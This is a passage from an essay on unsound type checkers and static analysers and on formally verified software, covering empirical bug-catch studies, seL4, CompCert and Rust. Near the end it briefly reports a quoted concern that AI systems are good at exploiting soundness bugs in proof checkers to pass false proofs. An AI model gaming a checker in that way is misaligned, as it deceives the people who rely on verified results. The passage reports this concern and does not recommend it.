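Even holes of the same kind can differ greatly in value. Heo, Oh and Yi (2017) showed this in *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis* with an analyser for C programs. The analyser follows text from outsiders through a program to find places where the program uses it as a template for output, which attackers can exploit. When the text passes into a library function whose code the analyser does not have, the analyser can either assume that outside text may come out again, which causes false alarms, or ignore the call and possibly lose track of the text.

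Bug-finding tools usually ignore all such calls, but Heo and colleagues tried to ignore only the harmless ones. In programs with known bugs, they made the analyser ignore one call at a time. They counted a call as harmless if ignoring it removed false alarms without hiding a real bug. They then trained a machine-learning model on the harmless calls to pick out similar ones in new programs. They tested the method on 13 programs with 106 known bugs.

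| Unknown library calls | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore none | 106 | 273 |
| Ignore those that seem harmless | 92 | 28 |
| Ignore all | 16 | 5 |

Ignoring the calls that seemed harmless removed 245 false alarms and hid 14 bugs. Ignoring all the other calls too removed only 23 more false alarms and hid another 76 bugs. One program contained 65 of those 76 bugs, so the exact figures mean little, but even without it, ignoring the other calls hid more bugs per false alarm removed. In the remaining 12 programs, ignoring the calls that seemed harmless removed 167 false alarms and hid 14 bugs, while ignoring the others removed 23 more false alarms and hid another 11 bugs.

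The results were less striking for a second kind of bug, in which a program reads or writes beyond the end of an array. The selective analyser found about 100 of 138 such bugs and gave about 265 false alarms. The strictest version found 118 but gave 677.

Holes therefore vary in how much they improve usability. NullAway's trust in libraries helps a great deal, because closing that hole would overwhelm programmers with warnings about code that works. Dart's rule for replaced operations helped almost not at all. Designers cannot easily predict which holes will help. Dart's designers thought that every hole in the language made programmers' lives easier, but they were wrong about several.

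How much closing a hole burdens programmers also depends on the rest of the language. Dart's sound rules for untyped values produced large numbers of warnings partly because the checker did not infer missing types. A checker that inferred that `x` in `var x = 5` is a number would not have to treat it as untyped.

### Declared and undeclared holes

Users can allow for a hole only if they know about it. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015), mainly demands that users be told about holes. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that was sound. They argued that handling every feature of a language soundly usually makes the results too imprecise to be useful. They proposed the word "soundy" for a tool that handles most features soundly and has specific, clearly identified holes, to distinguish it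 from a tool whose designers do not care about soundness.

"In Defense of Soundiness" accepted such holes but objected to how researchers reported them. Papers often mentioned a hole only in passing, so a casual reader could conclude that the tool was sound. Even openly declaring a hole could mislead readers. A JavaScript tool might be sound except for `eval`, a command that runs text as code, but according to the manifesto, very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely. The manifesto therefore called for researchers to measure how each hole affected the programs they tested. Two of its ten authors later did so, Møller in the Dart study and Sridharan in the study of NullAway.

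Even when a design's deliberate holes are declared, the checker itself can contain mistakes. The checker for the Rust programming language is supposed to rule out memory errors, such as using data after the program has discarded it. Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, studied 30 reports, filed between 2022 and 2025, of programs that the checker approved but that the person reporting said it should have rejected. Eleven of the problems could lead to memory errors. Most of the others were inconsistencies, in which the checker approved one program and rejected a very similar one.

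In one case, the checker correctly determines that a function may only receive data that lasts until the program ends. If the programmer stores the function in a variable and calls it from there, the checker no longer enforces this restriction, so the program can use data that no longer exists. Someone had reported the same problem in 2015, and it was still in the version of Rust that Sim and colleagues tested.

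The developers had fixed 18 of the 30 problems, including 7 of the 11 that could cause memory errors. Sim and colleagues counted reports, not failures in released software, so the harm may have been small. But users could not have allowed for these holes, because nobody knew about most of them. Many had existed since the developers added the affected feature. Automated testing had found crashes in Rust's compiler, the program that contains the checker, but no cases of unsoundness. Unsoundness is harder to detect than a crash because the tester has to know that the checker should have rejected the program.

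## How many bugs partial checkers catch

Holes in a checker are only worth accepting if it still catches a useful number of bugs. Researchers have tried to measure how many bugs such checkers catch by running them on old bugs, comparing projects written in different languages, and giving programmers tasks with and without types.

### Replaying old JavaScript bugs

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) asked how many bugs in JavaScript projects a type checker would have reported if the developers had used one. They tested TypeScript and Flow, a Facebook checker that also adds types to JavaScript but whose designers aimed for soundness.

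The researchers drew a random sample of 400 bugs from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each bug had a report and a later change that fixed it. For each one, they retrieved the code as it stood just before the fix. They read the report and the fix to work out which types the developers had intended, and added those types to the part of the program that the fix had changed. Where they could not tell, they wrote `any`. Then they ran the checkers. One of their examples looks like this:

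```js
function addNumbers(x, y) { return x + y; }
console.log(addNumbers(3, "0"));
```

The program should print 3 but it prints 30 because JavaScript turns the number 3 into text and joins it to "0". The fix replaced the text "0" with the number 0, so a reader can infer that both inputs should be numbers. Once someone declares `x` and `y` as numbers, both checkers report an error on the second line.

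Gao and colleagues counted a bug as detectable if adding or changing type annotations made the checker reject the faulty program and those annotations would also be right in a correct version. Without the second condition, a researcher could "detect" any bug by writing a false type, for example by declaring the sum of two numbers to be a true-or-false value.

The three researchers allowed themselves ten minutes per bug, then spent as long as they needed on the 18 still undecided. To test their judgement, all three independently rated the same 80 bugs and agreed unanimously about 86% of the time.

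Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share lies between 11.5% and 18.5%. Together the two checkers caught 63 different bugs, because they caught mostly the same ones. Researchers still cite the 15% figure nine years later, for example in *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026).

The figure is probably too low as a measure of everything a checker catches. Every bug in the sample had reached the project's public history, often after tests and a review by colleagues. The sample therefore leaves out mistakes that programmers fix while typing because the checker underlines them.

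In other respects, the method favours the checkers. The researchers knew where each bug was and what the right types were, but a developer who misunderstands a function may also write the wrong type for it. The method also assumes that developers add types throughout their code and act on every error. Gao and colleagues replied that changes that introduce bugs are usually small, with a median of 10 lines, so a developer whose program already had types would have little new code to annotate.

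The annotations needed to catch a bug averaged 1.7 words or symbols in Flow and 2.4 in TypeScript, and took about four and five minutes of work respectively. These figures are for annotating a few lines around a known bug, not a whole program. In a review of the study, Wilson (2021) pointed out that it cannot show whether types are worth the effort, because developers might have found more bugs by spending the time on tests. But an engineering manager at Microsoft told the researchers that he would adopt any change that cut bugs by 10% overnight, unless it did something like double development time.

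### Errors that types do not describe

Neither checker caught the other 337 bugs. Of these, 78% were specification errors, in which the program's values had acceptable types but the program did not do what its developers wanted. For example, if an online shop adds a discount to the price instead of subtracting it, a type checker reports no error because all the values are numbers. The largest group of the remaining bugs was wrong text, such as a mistyped web address. Most type checkers do not distinguish one piece of text from another.

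In the earlier formula, 15% is scope multiplied by catch rate. The specification errors suggest that the figure is low mainly because the scope is narrow.

A change in TypeScript during the study supports this. Version 2.0 added an option that stops programs from using null, or JavaScript's similar `undefined`, where they need a real value. Gao and colleagues found that 22 of the 60 bugs were detectable only with the new version. Checking for one more kind of error raised the number of bugs TypeScript caught by 58%.

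Tools other than type checkers can extend the scope further. Mehrpour and LaToza collected problems that programmers had found while reviewing each other's code and rewrote them as rules that a tool could check. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), they concluded that such rules might catch as many as three quarters of the bugs. But somebody has to write each rule, and people often think of a rule only after the bug has happened. Formal verification has the same difficulty, since people can leave things out of a specification or get them wrong.

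### Python

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, repeated the experiment with mypy, a type checker for Python. They also took 400 bug reports, from 210 projects, and added types to the code from before each fix. They used a more concrete test, counting a bug as detectable only if mypy reported an error in the faulty version that disappeared in the fixed version with the same annotations.

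In one case, a program that keeps track of brain scans looked up a record in a database. The lookup returns `None`, Python's null, when it finds nothing. The program passed this result straight to a function that expected a record, and crashed. If the lookup's declared return type includes `None`, mypy flags the line that passes the result on.

Mypy caught 43 of the 400 bugs, or 11%. However, developers often label requests for new features or for cleaner versions of working code as bugs. Khan and colleagues sorted the reports by hand and found that only 219 concerned code that did not work. Mypy caught 33 of those, or 15%. The match with the JavaScript result is partly luck, since the true share could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower. The sample was also less varied than it appears, because 101 of the 400 reports came from one project, the server-management tool Ansible.

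Mishandled null values were the most common kind of bug that mypy caught, with 14 cases. It usually missed bugs that had to be fixed by adding code or changing a value. Developers who introduced the bugs mypy caught did not differ significantly in experience from those who introduced the bugs it missed, so type errors are not limited to beginners.

In other measurements for Python, checkers caught between 5% and 35% of bugs. *The Power of Types* (2024) reports how many bugs checkers find in programs with and without annotations. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran three checkers on 40 bugs without adding any types.

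| Bugs | Types in the code | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 219 coding errors (Khan and colleagues) | added by the researchers | 15% |
| Real bugs in *The Power of Types* | none | 5% |
| Bugs in annotated programs in *The Power of Types* | already there | 15% to 18%, depending on the checker |
| 40 bugs cited in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* | no types added | 35%, with three checkers together |

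The 35% is based on only 14 bugs, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The gap between 5% and 15% or more is more informative, because it suggests that developers who install a checker but do not write types may get only a third of the benefit.

These figures don't measure how many type errors the checkers miss, because the samples contain bugs of every kind. For *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, Oh and Oh (2024) collected 68 type errors from 20 open-source projects. Existing tools together found 16 of them, or 24%. The researchers studied what the missed errors had in common and built Pyinder, which found 34 of the 68. Pyinder missed half of the errors even though they had developed it from the same set, so catch rates can be low even for the kind of bug a tool is designed to find.

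### Bug finders for Java and C

Java has always had a type checker, so developers fix ordinary type errors before a program can run. Other bug-finding tools for Java have to find bugs among the mistakes that remain. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used tools of this kind on 15 projects with 594 known bugs. They used software to match the tools' warnings to the bugs, then checked each match by hand because a warning near a bug may be about something else.

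*How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that the three tools together found 4.5% of the bugs, or about 27. It also reports a test of one of the tools, SpotBugs, on bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement. SpotBugs flagged about 12% of them. This count is generous because it includes any warning on the right line, whatever the warning was about. To reach 12%, the researchers had to turn on every warning, including warnings that SpotBugs rates as low-confidence, and the tool then produced more than 200 million warnings.

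Tools do better on the kinds of bugs they target. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* tested six tools on 192 security flaws in 27 C programs. Each tool missed between 47% and 80% of the flaws, depending on the tool and how the researchers counted. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69% but increased the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points. The same tools had performed well in earlier tests on planted bugs. Testers tend to plant well-known types of bugs, which are also the types the tools' designers had in mind.

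### Comparing projects

If type checkers prevent bugs, projects in typed languages should have fewer of them. In 2014, Ray and colleagues tested this on 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed the data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019).

Ray and colleagues counted bugs through commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project's history. They treated a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

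log(expected bug fixes) = a + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + language term

The first four variables control for the tendency of large, old and busy projects to fix more bugs whatever their language. The language term captures any remaining difference. For TypeScript it was −0.43, which means about 0.65 times as many bug fixes as average (e^−0.43 ≈ 0.65). This was the best result of the 17 languages. Haskell, which has a strict type checker, also did well, while JavaScript, Python and C++ did worse than average.

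The TypeScript result was an artefact. TypeScript files end in ".ts", but so do some files that hold translations of a program's menus and messages. Some of the "TypeScript" commits dated from 2003, nine years before Microsoft released the language. Only 16 of the 41 projects contained any TypeScript, and the three largest of those held only type descriptions of JavaScript libraries, not programs. Berger and colleagues therefore left TypeScript out. In the 2017 version of the original paper, TypeScript's term had already changed from −0.43 to +0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

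The original study also counted Google's V8, which runs JavaScript but is mostly written in C++, as the largest JavaScript project, because its data left out nearly all of V8's C++ files. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check 400 commits. Of the commits that the original study had labelled as bug fixes, 36% were not. One was mislabelled because its description mentioned "infix operators", which contains the letters "fix".

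After all the corrections, only 4 of the 11 languages that had stood out from the average in the original study still did. C++ had about 17% more bug fixes than average, and Haskell, Clojure and Ruby had between 8% and 14% fewer. Type checking does not seem to explain this, since Clojure and Ruby check types only while the program runs. Individual projects also differed far more than languages did.

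In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019), the original researchers objected that they had reported only a weak association and had warned that it might have other causes. That is true, but many readers ignored the warning. Berger and colleagues counted the papers that discussed the original results and found that far more described the language as a cause of the difference than as merely associated with it.

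### Why the comparisons mislead

Even perfect data would leave confounders, which are factors that affect both the language a team chooses and the number of bugs it records. People write operating systems in C and web pages in JavaScript, and operating systems are harder to get right. Bug fixes also tend to make up a smaller share of commits as a project ages, so a language with many old projects may seem safer than it is. The model can adjust for a project's age, but not for the skill of its developers or how carefully they describe their commits.

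*To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) avoided some of these problems by comparing two closely related languages, JavaScript and TypeScript. The study covered 604 applications written mainly in one of the two, leaving out libraries and programming tools. "Code smells" are patterns that often make code hard to maintain. GitHub users give a project "stars" to show they like it.

| | JavaScript | TypeScript |
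|---|---|---|
| Applications | 299 | 305 |
| Code smells per 1,000 lines (average) | 26 | 13 |
| Share of commits that fix a bug (average) | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Days to resolve a bug report (average) | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Lines of code (median) | 7,200 | 11,200 |
| Stars (median) | 84 | 738 |

The TypeScript code was tidier, but a larger share of its commits fixed bugs. TypeScript projects that used `any` more often did not have a larger share of bug-fixing commits, although `any` turns off some of the checking and so should let more bugs through.

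TypeScript probably does not cause bugs. The TypeScript projects were larger, and teams may choose the language for harder problems. The TypeScript projects also had nearly three times as many bug reports in total, so their teams may record bugs more thoroughly. A team that fixes each bug in a separate commit will seem to have more bugs than one that fixes five in one commit. Bogner and Merkel considered such explanations but found none fully convincing, partly because they do not explain why `any` made no difference.

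Bogner and Merkel also wrote that their results directly contradict the 15% that Gao and colleagues found. That goes too far, because their comparison could hardly have detected an effect of this size. If TypeScript prevented 15% of bugs and the projects were otherwise identical, the share of commits that fix bugs would fall from 12.6% to about 10.9%. The observed difference was almost five times as large and in the opposite direction. Whatever caused it would easily have hidden a benefit of that size.

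### Experiments with programmers

An experimenter can remove confounding by deciding who works with types. In 2010, Stefan Hanenberg ran one of the largest such experiments, with 49 students. He designed a programming language in two versions, one with a static type checker and one without. Each student used one version to write a parser, a program that works out the structure of a text. According to Bogner and Merkel's summary, the type checker did not significantly improve the time students needed or the quality of their parsers, which Hanenberg measured with 400 tests. Students with the type checker even took longer to correct type errors than those without it.

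Later experiments found more benefit from types. In 2012, Kleinschmager and colleagues had 36 people work in both Java, which has static types, and Groovy, a related language in which types are optional. Types saved time in four of five tasks that used unfamiliar code and in both tasks that required fixing type errors. They made no difference in the two tasks with semantic errors, in which the types are right but the program does the wrong thing. Hanenberg and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a later paper. According to Wilson, they also found that programmers without static types switched between files more often, which may be why those programmers took longer.

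The experiments' results may differ because the tasks were different. Someone maintaining another person's code can learn from the types what each function expects, which a student writing a small program from scratch already knows.

Fischer and colleagues compared TypeScript with JavaScript, with and without code completion, in which the editor suggests what to type next. Khan and colleagues report that participants finished sooner with TypeScript. Wilson interprets the results to mean that the types themselves helped, beyond allowing better suggestions. An unsound checker can therefore save programmers time, whatever its effect on bugs.

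These experiments mostly measured speed, on tasks much shorter than a real project. Random assignment makes their results easier to interpret than those from a comparison of GitHub projects, but the experiments can't show how many bugs a team would avoid over several years.

### Code written by AI

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by six AI models were type errors. The other 6% were syntax mistakes, such as a missing bracket. A compilation error is one that the compiler reports when it translates a program into a form that can run. The models, whose weights anyone can download, wrote short programs for two standard collections of exercises.

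The 94% figure is the share of compiler-reported errors that are type errors. TypeScript's compiler checks little besides syntax and types, so almost any error it reports that is not a syntax error must be a type error. The figure excludes bugs in programs that compile but give the wrong answer. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, a post for programmers, cites the figure correctly but then applies it to all failures, inviting readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away".

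An experiment by Mündler and colleagues shows roughly how many bugs a partial checker would prevent. A language model writes a program in small pieces, each a few characters long. The researchers built a checker that examines each proposed piece and rejects any that could not lead to a correctly typed program. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The checker rejects a closing bracket but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

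When the models wrote or translated programs, the method removed 75% of compilation errors in one collection of exercises and 52% in the other. (Some errors remained because a model blocked from writing its first choice of code sometimes kept adding needless text until it reached the length limit.) Yet the number of working programs rose only slightly. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from solving 79.6% of the exercises to 81.8% in the first collection, and from 76.3% to 76.6% in the second. Across all six models and both collections, the method eliminated between 1% and 11% of failures when the models wrote new programs, with an average of 5%.

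Mündler and colleagues report that, for two of the stronger models, about two thirds of the programs that needed a correction to compile then worked. So type errors seem to have caused only a small part of these models' failures.

The models are also much weaker than those that programmers use in 2026. Among the three Gemma models from Google, the larger ones made fewer compilation errors. But such errors may become common again on harder tasks. Mündler and colleagues cite a test in which leading models of the time produced Rust programs that failed to compile in 18% to 39% of cases.

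*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classifies the errors in model-written code in several languages, separating compilation errors from runtime errors. The most common compilation error in both C++ (56.6%) and C (35.5%) was a missing import, where the model uses something from a library without the line that makes the library available. Mündler and colleagues would have counted many comparable mistakes in TypeScript as type errors, because their category includes any name that the program has not declared. The share of "type errors" therefore depends on the language and on how researchers define the category.

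Compilation errors are also among the least dangerous errors an AI model can make, because the compiler always reports them and the model can try again before anyone uses the program.

### Strict and loose checkers on the same bugs

The evidence from old bugs, experiments and AI-written code all indicates that type checkers catch a useful minority of bugs, and that most of the rest occur when a correctly typed program does the wrong thing. Comparisons between projects neither confirm nor refute this, because their confounders are larger than the effect.

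If so, soundness has limited room to help, because it raises the catch rate within a checker's scope but does nothing about specification errors. The results for Flow and TypeScript fit this view. Flow caught only three bugs that TypeScript missed, all because TypeScript lets a program join text to a null value, which can print the word "null" in the middle of a sentence. TypeScript caught three that Flow missed. Two involved a common JavaScript way of looking up a value by name that Flow did not fully support, and the third arose because Flow was too permissive about the object that represents the browser window. These differences are small compared with the 22 bugs that depended on TypeScript's new null checks.

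But this comparison did not test soundness. Flow was designed to be sound but wasn't, and the researchers used `any` to switch off both checkers wherever they were unsure of a type. Flow and TypeScript also differ in many other ways.

Tomassi and Rubio-González (2021), in *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors at Finding Null Pointer Exceptions*, ran five tools of different strictness on 102 null errors from 42 Java projects. Each error had a test that made the program crash, and each tool ran with its usual settings. Infer and SpotBugs are general bug finders, which are not guaranteed to find every bug. Uber's NullAway, Eradicate and the Checker Framework's Nullness Checker are type checkers for null. The Nullness Checker is designed to verify that a program contains no null errors.

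It was hard to decide whether a tool had found a bug, because a program may create a null value in one file and crash on it in another. The researchers looked for warnings about any line that had run before the crash, and for warnings that disappeared once the developers fixed the bug. They then reviewed these warnings by hand.

The five tools together found 30 of the 102 errors, and Eradicate found most of those. They also produced more than 500,000 warnings about null. Even the checker designed to be strictest missed at least 72 errors that were within its scope. The test shows what happens when someone runs a strict tool on code that nobody prepared for it, so it does not show that soundness is useless. A type checker's guarantee depends on the annotations in the program, and NullAway, for instance, assumes by default that a value without one is never null. Programmers who had used one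 of these checkers from the start would have written the annotations and dealt with the warnings one at a time.

None of these researchers randomly assigned programmers to a sound and an unsound version of the same checker. Hanenberg's experiment compared a type checker with none, and the replay studies had no programmers whose habits could change. A randomized comparison of the two versions would have to run long enough for people to react to the sound version's extra false alarms. Some might write more careful code, while others might silence the checker with `any` and end up with less protection than the unsound version would have given.

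## What strict guarantees prevent and what they leave open

Developers have used machine-checked proofs to show that an operating-system kernel and a compiler meet their specifications. People have since spent years looking for bugs in such software, and most of the bugs they found were outside the parts that the proofs cover. The programming language Rust offers a narrower strict guarantee, which far more people use because it doesn't require them to write proofs.

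### Proving a kernel correct

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which memory each program may use, so a single bug in it can expose everything on the machine. The developers of seL4, a small kernel, finished proving its C code correct in 2009. They described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each operation must do, an executable prototype that fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself.

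They then proved that each level follows the one above it. Let s be a state of the lower level, σ a state of the upper level, and R(s, σ) the statement that both describe the same situation. The central step of the proof is:

if R(s, σ) holds and the lower level can step from s to s′, then the upper level permits a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

Applying this repeatedly shows that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids, however long it runs. The argument resembles "preservation" in a proof of type soundness, but it covers everything the kernel does, not just the kinds of data it handles. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

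In 2009, seL4's developers assumed that the hardware, the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel all worked correctly. They have since built a tool that checks the compiler's output, so on some processors they no longer need to trust the compiler, according to *What the Proofs Assume*. They still rely on manual review for the assembly code, the start-up code and some memory hardware. They also can't prove that the specification describes what users want.

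The seL4 proof took much more work than the kernel itself. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. About 20 of these went to the proof, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. The verified compiler CompCert took less work, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI models have since greatly reduced the work needed to write such proofs.

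Before the developers of the seL4 kernel began to verify its C code in earnest, students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. According to seL4's project page, nobody has found a case since 2009 in which the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own count, and it leaves out behaviour that the specification permits but users did not want.

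### Random programs against C compilers

To verify a C compiler, developers define mathematically what C programs mean and what each processor instruction does. They then prove that the compiler's output behaves as the original program should.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct answer, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined.

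Here is one of the programs that exposed a bug:

```c
int foo(void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, meaning false, because 1 is not greater than 255. But a version of the GCC compiler that came with the Ubuntu operating system translated it into code that returned 1.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

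CompCert also had bugs at first. Six of them caused it to silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C program and works out what its expressions mean. In one case, the compiled code evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true.

Two more bugs arose because CompCert's mathematical specification of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can hold. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't hold anything below −32,768. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers, and it did. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

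CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Csmith found no wrong translations in the next version in about six years of processor time. It never found a bug in CompCert's optimizer, the part that rewrites programs to run faster, although it found optimizer bugs in every other compiler it tested.

The result is strong evidence that CompCert's optimizer is correct, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to look for bugs there. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler. Csmith's programs contained no text, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, so the test could not reveal mistakes in how CompCert handled them.

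### Verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so it can keep working if one fails. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data even when messages arrive late or twice. These protocols are hard to implement correctly.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) over more than eight months of searching.

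| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code and assumptions connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Implementation of the protocol | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang, and others made them give wrong answers. For example, when a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open a file of saved data. If that failed for any reason, such as too many open files, the server treated the file as missing. It could then answer requests as if nobody had ever stored anything.

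One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function that listed them ran out of memory. The function met its specification, which did not cover memory use.

One specification bug concerned duplicate requests. For example, a client might ask a server to add 1 to a counter, and the network might deliver the message twice. IronFleet discarded such duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the program no longer discarded them, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving. They added a comment to make the limit clear.

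A combination of two mistakes in IronFleet's tools caused the most alarming failure. The prover, which checks the mathematics, came with incompatible files and crashed at startup. The build tool read a message reporting no errors but missed a second one reporting the crash, so it approved every program, even one that asserted something plainly false.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, 230 in the storage code and 160 in the management tools. They warn against comparing totals, because the verified systems were prototypes with far fewer features. But the breakdown suggests that a perfect proof of the protocol alone would have prevented about 2% of these 555 bugs. Protocol bugs may matter more than most, since they can leave servers with conflicting copies of the data.

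Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy. A single programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but in verified code it causes one only if a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it.

### Bugs in verified software since 2025

Recent reports mostly fit the same pattern, although they include more errors in specifications. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified encryption libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some data. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. For example, a specification of one encryption method left out a required mathematical step.

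The developers disagree. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code and that its documentation showed which modules had proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) disputes the first point. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, added to the list of bugs after this exchange. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a bug in verified code, because code can match its specification even when the specification is wrong.

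Both sides agree that most bugs are outside the verified code. Bhargavan also describes HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often.

AI-written software has similar weak points. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses files, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. One of their main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte,

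decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This theorem would also hold for a program that left all data unchanged, so the agents needed other theorems about the compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, an AI agent attacked lean-zip with 105 million automated tests. The tests found no memory errors in the code that Lean had verified. However, a 156-byte file could make the program request far more memory than the computer had, because the unverified code that reads archive files trusted a size written in the file.

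Another file of the same size exposed an error in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space.

AI can prove that programs meet their specifications faster than people can check the specifications. *Vero* (2026) presents 43 software projects for testing whether AI agents can build verified programs. While preparing them, the researchers let agents try to prove that the specifications were faulty, for example because no program could satisfy them. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the projects. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 faulty specifications from a similar test, including one that accepted an empty answer as correct.

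Developers disagree about how much of this work to leave to AI. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* recommends that people write the trusted parts by hand and use AI only for the proofs. In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents also wrote the trusted code that reads input files, and no human read it. The developers instead had two checkers examine each type of file, so that a mistake in one checker would usually make the two disagree. But both checkers could still share an error in the specification.

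Even the software that checks proofs can be wrong. In July 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that it passed both Lean's core checker and an independent one. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make the core checker accept any theorem. The independent checker had a different bug, and one false proof could exploit both. The developers fixed the core checker's bug within days, but Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs". An honest proof is unlikely to depend on such a bug, so the danger is greatest when the proof's author has a reason to cheat.

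### Ownership in Rust

Rust's guarantee covers memory errors. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of an array or use memory after freeing it, and attackers exploit such errors to take over computers. Rust's checker prevents many of them by controlling which parts of a program may use a value.

Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value. At any moment, either any number of borrowers may read it or a single borrower may change it, and no borrower may outlast the value itself. For example, the checker rejects this program:

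```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20];   // 1
let first = &scores[0];          // 2
scores.push(30);                 // 3
println!("{first}");             // 4
```

Line 2 borrows the first score, and line 3 adds a third score to the list. If the list has no room to grow, the program has to move it to another part of memory. `first` would then refer to the old location, which may already hold something else. The checker reports an error on line 3 because line 4 still uses `first`. A C++ compiler would accept the equivalent program, which might print nonsense.

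The cat got into TypeScript's list of dogs because two names referred to the same list and the program could change it. Rust normally forbids that combination. When Rust can't check something in advance, such as whether a position is past the end of an array, it checks while the program runs and stops the program if the check fails.

Like any sound checker, Rust's also rejects some harmless programs. Programmers can bypass some of its restrictions by marking a block of code `unsafe`:

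```rust
fn first(list: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    if list.is_empty() { return None; }
    Some(unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(0) })
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads an item without testing whether it exists. This is safe here because the line above handles empty lists, but the checker can't confirm that, so the programmer has to. The rest of the program can call `first` like any other function. If the programmer had forgotten to test for an empty list, the program might fail far from this function, but a reviewer could start looking for the cause in the `unsafe` blocks and the code around them.

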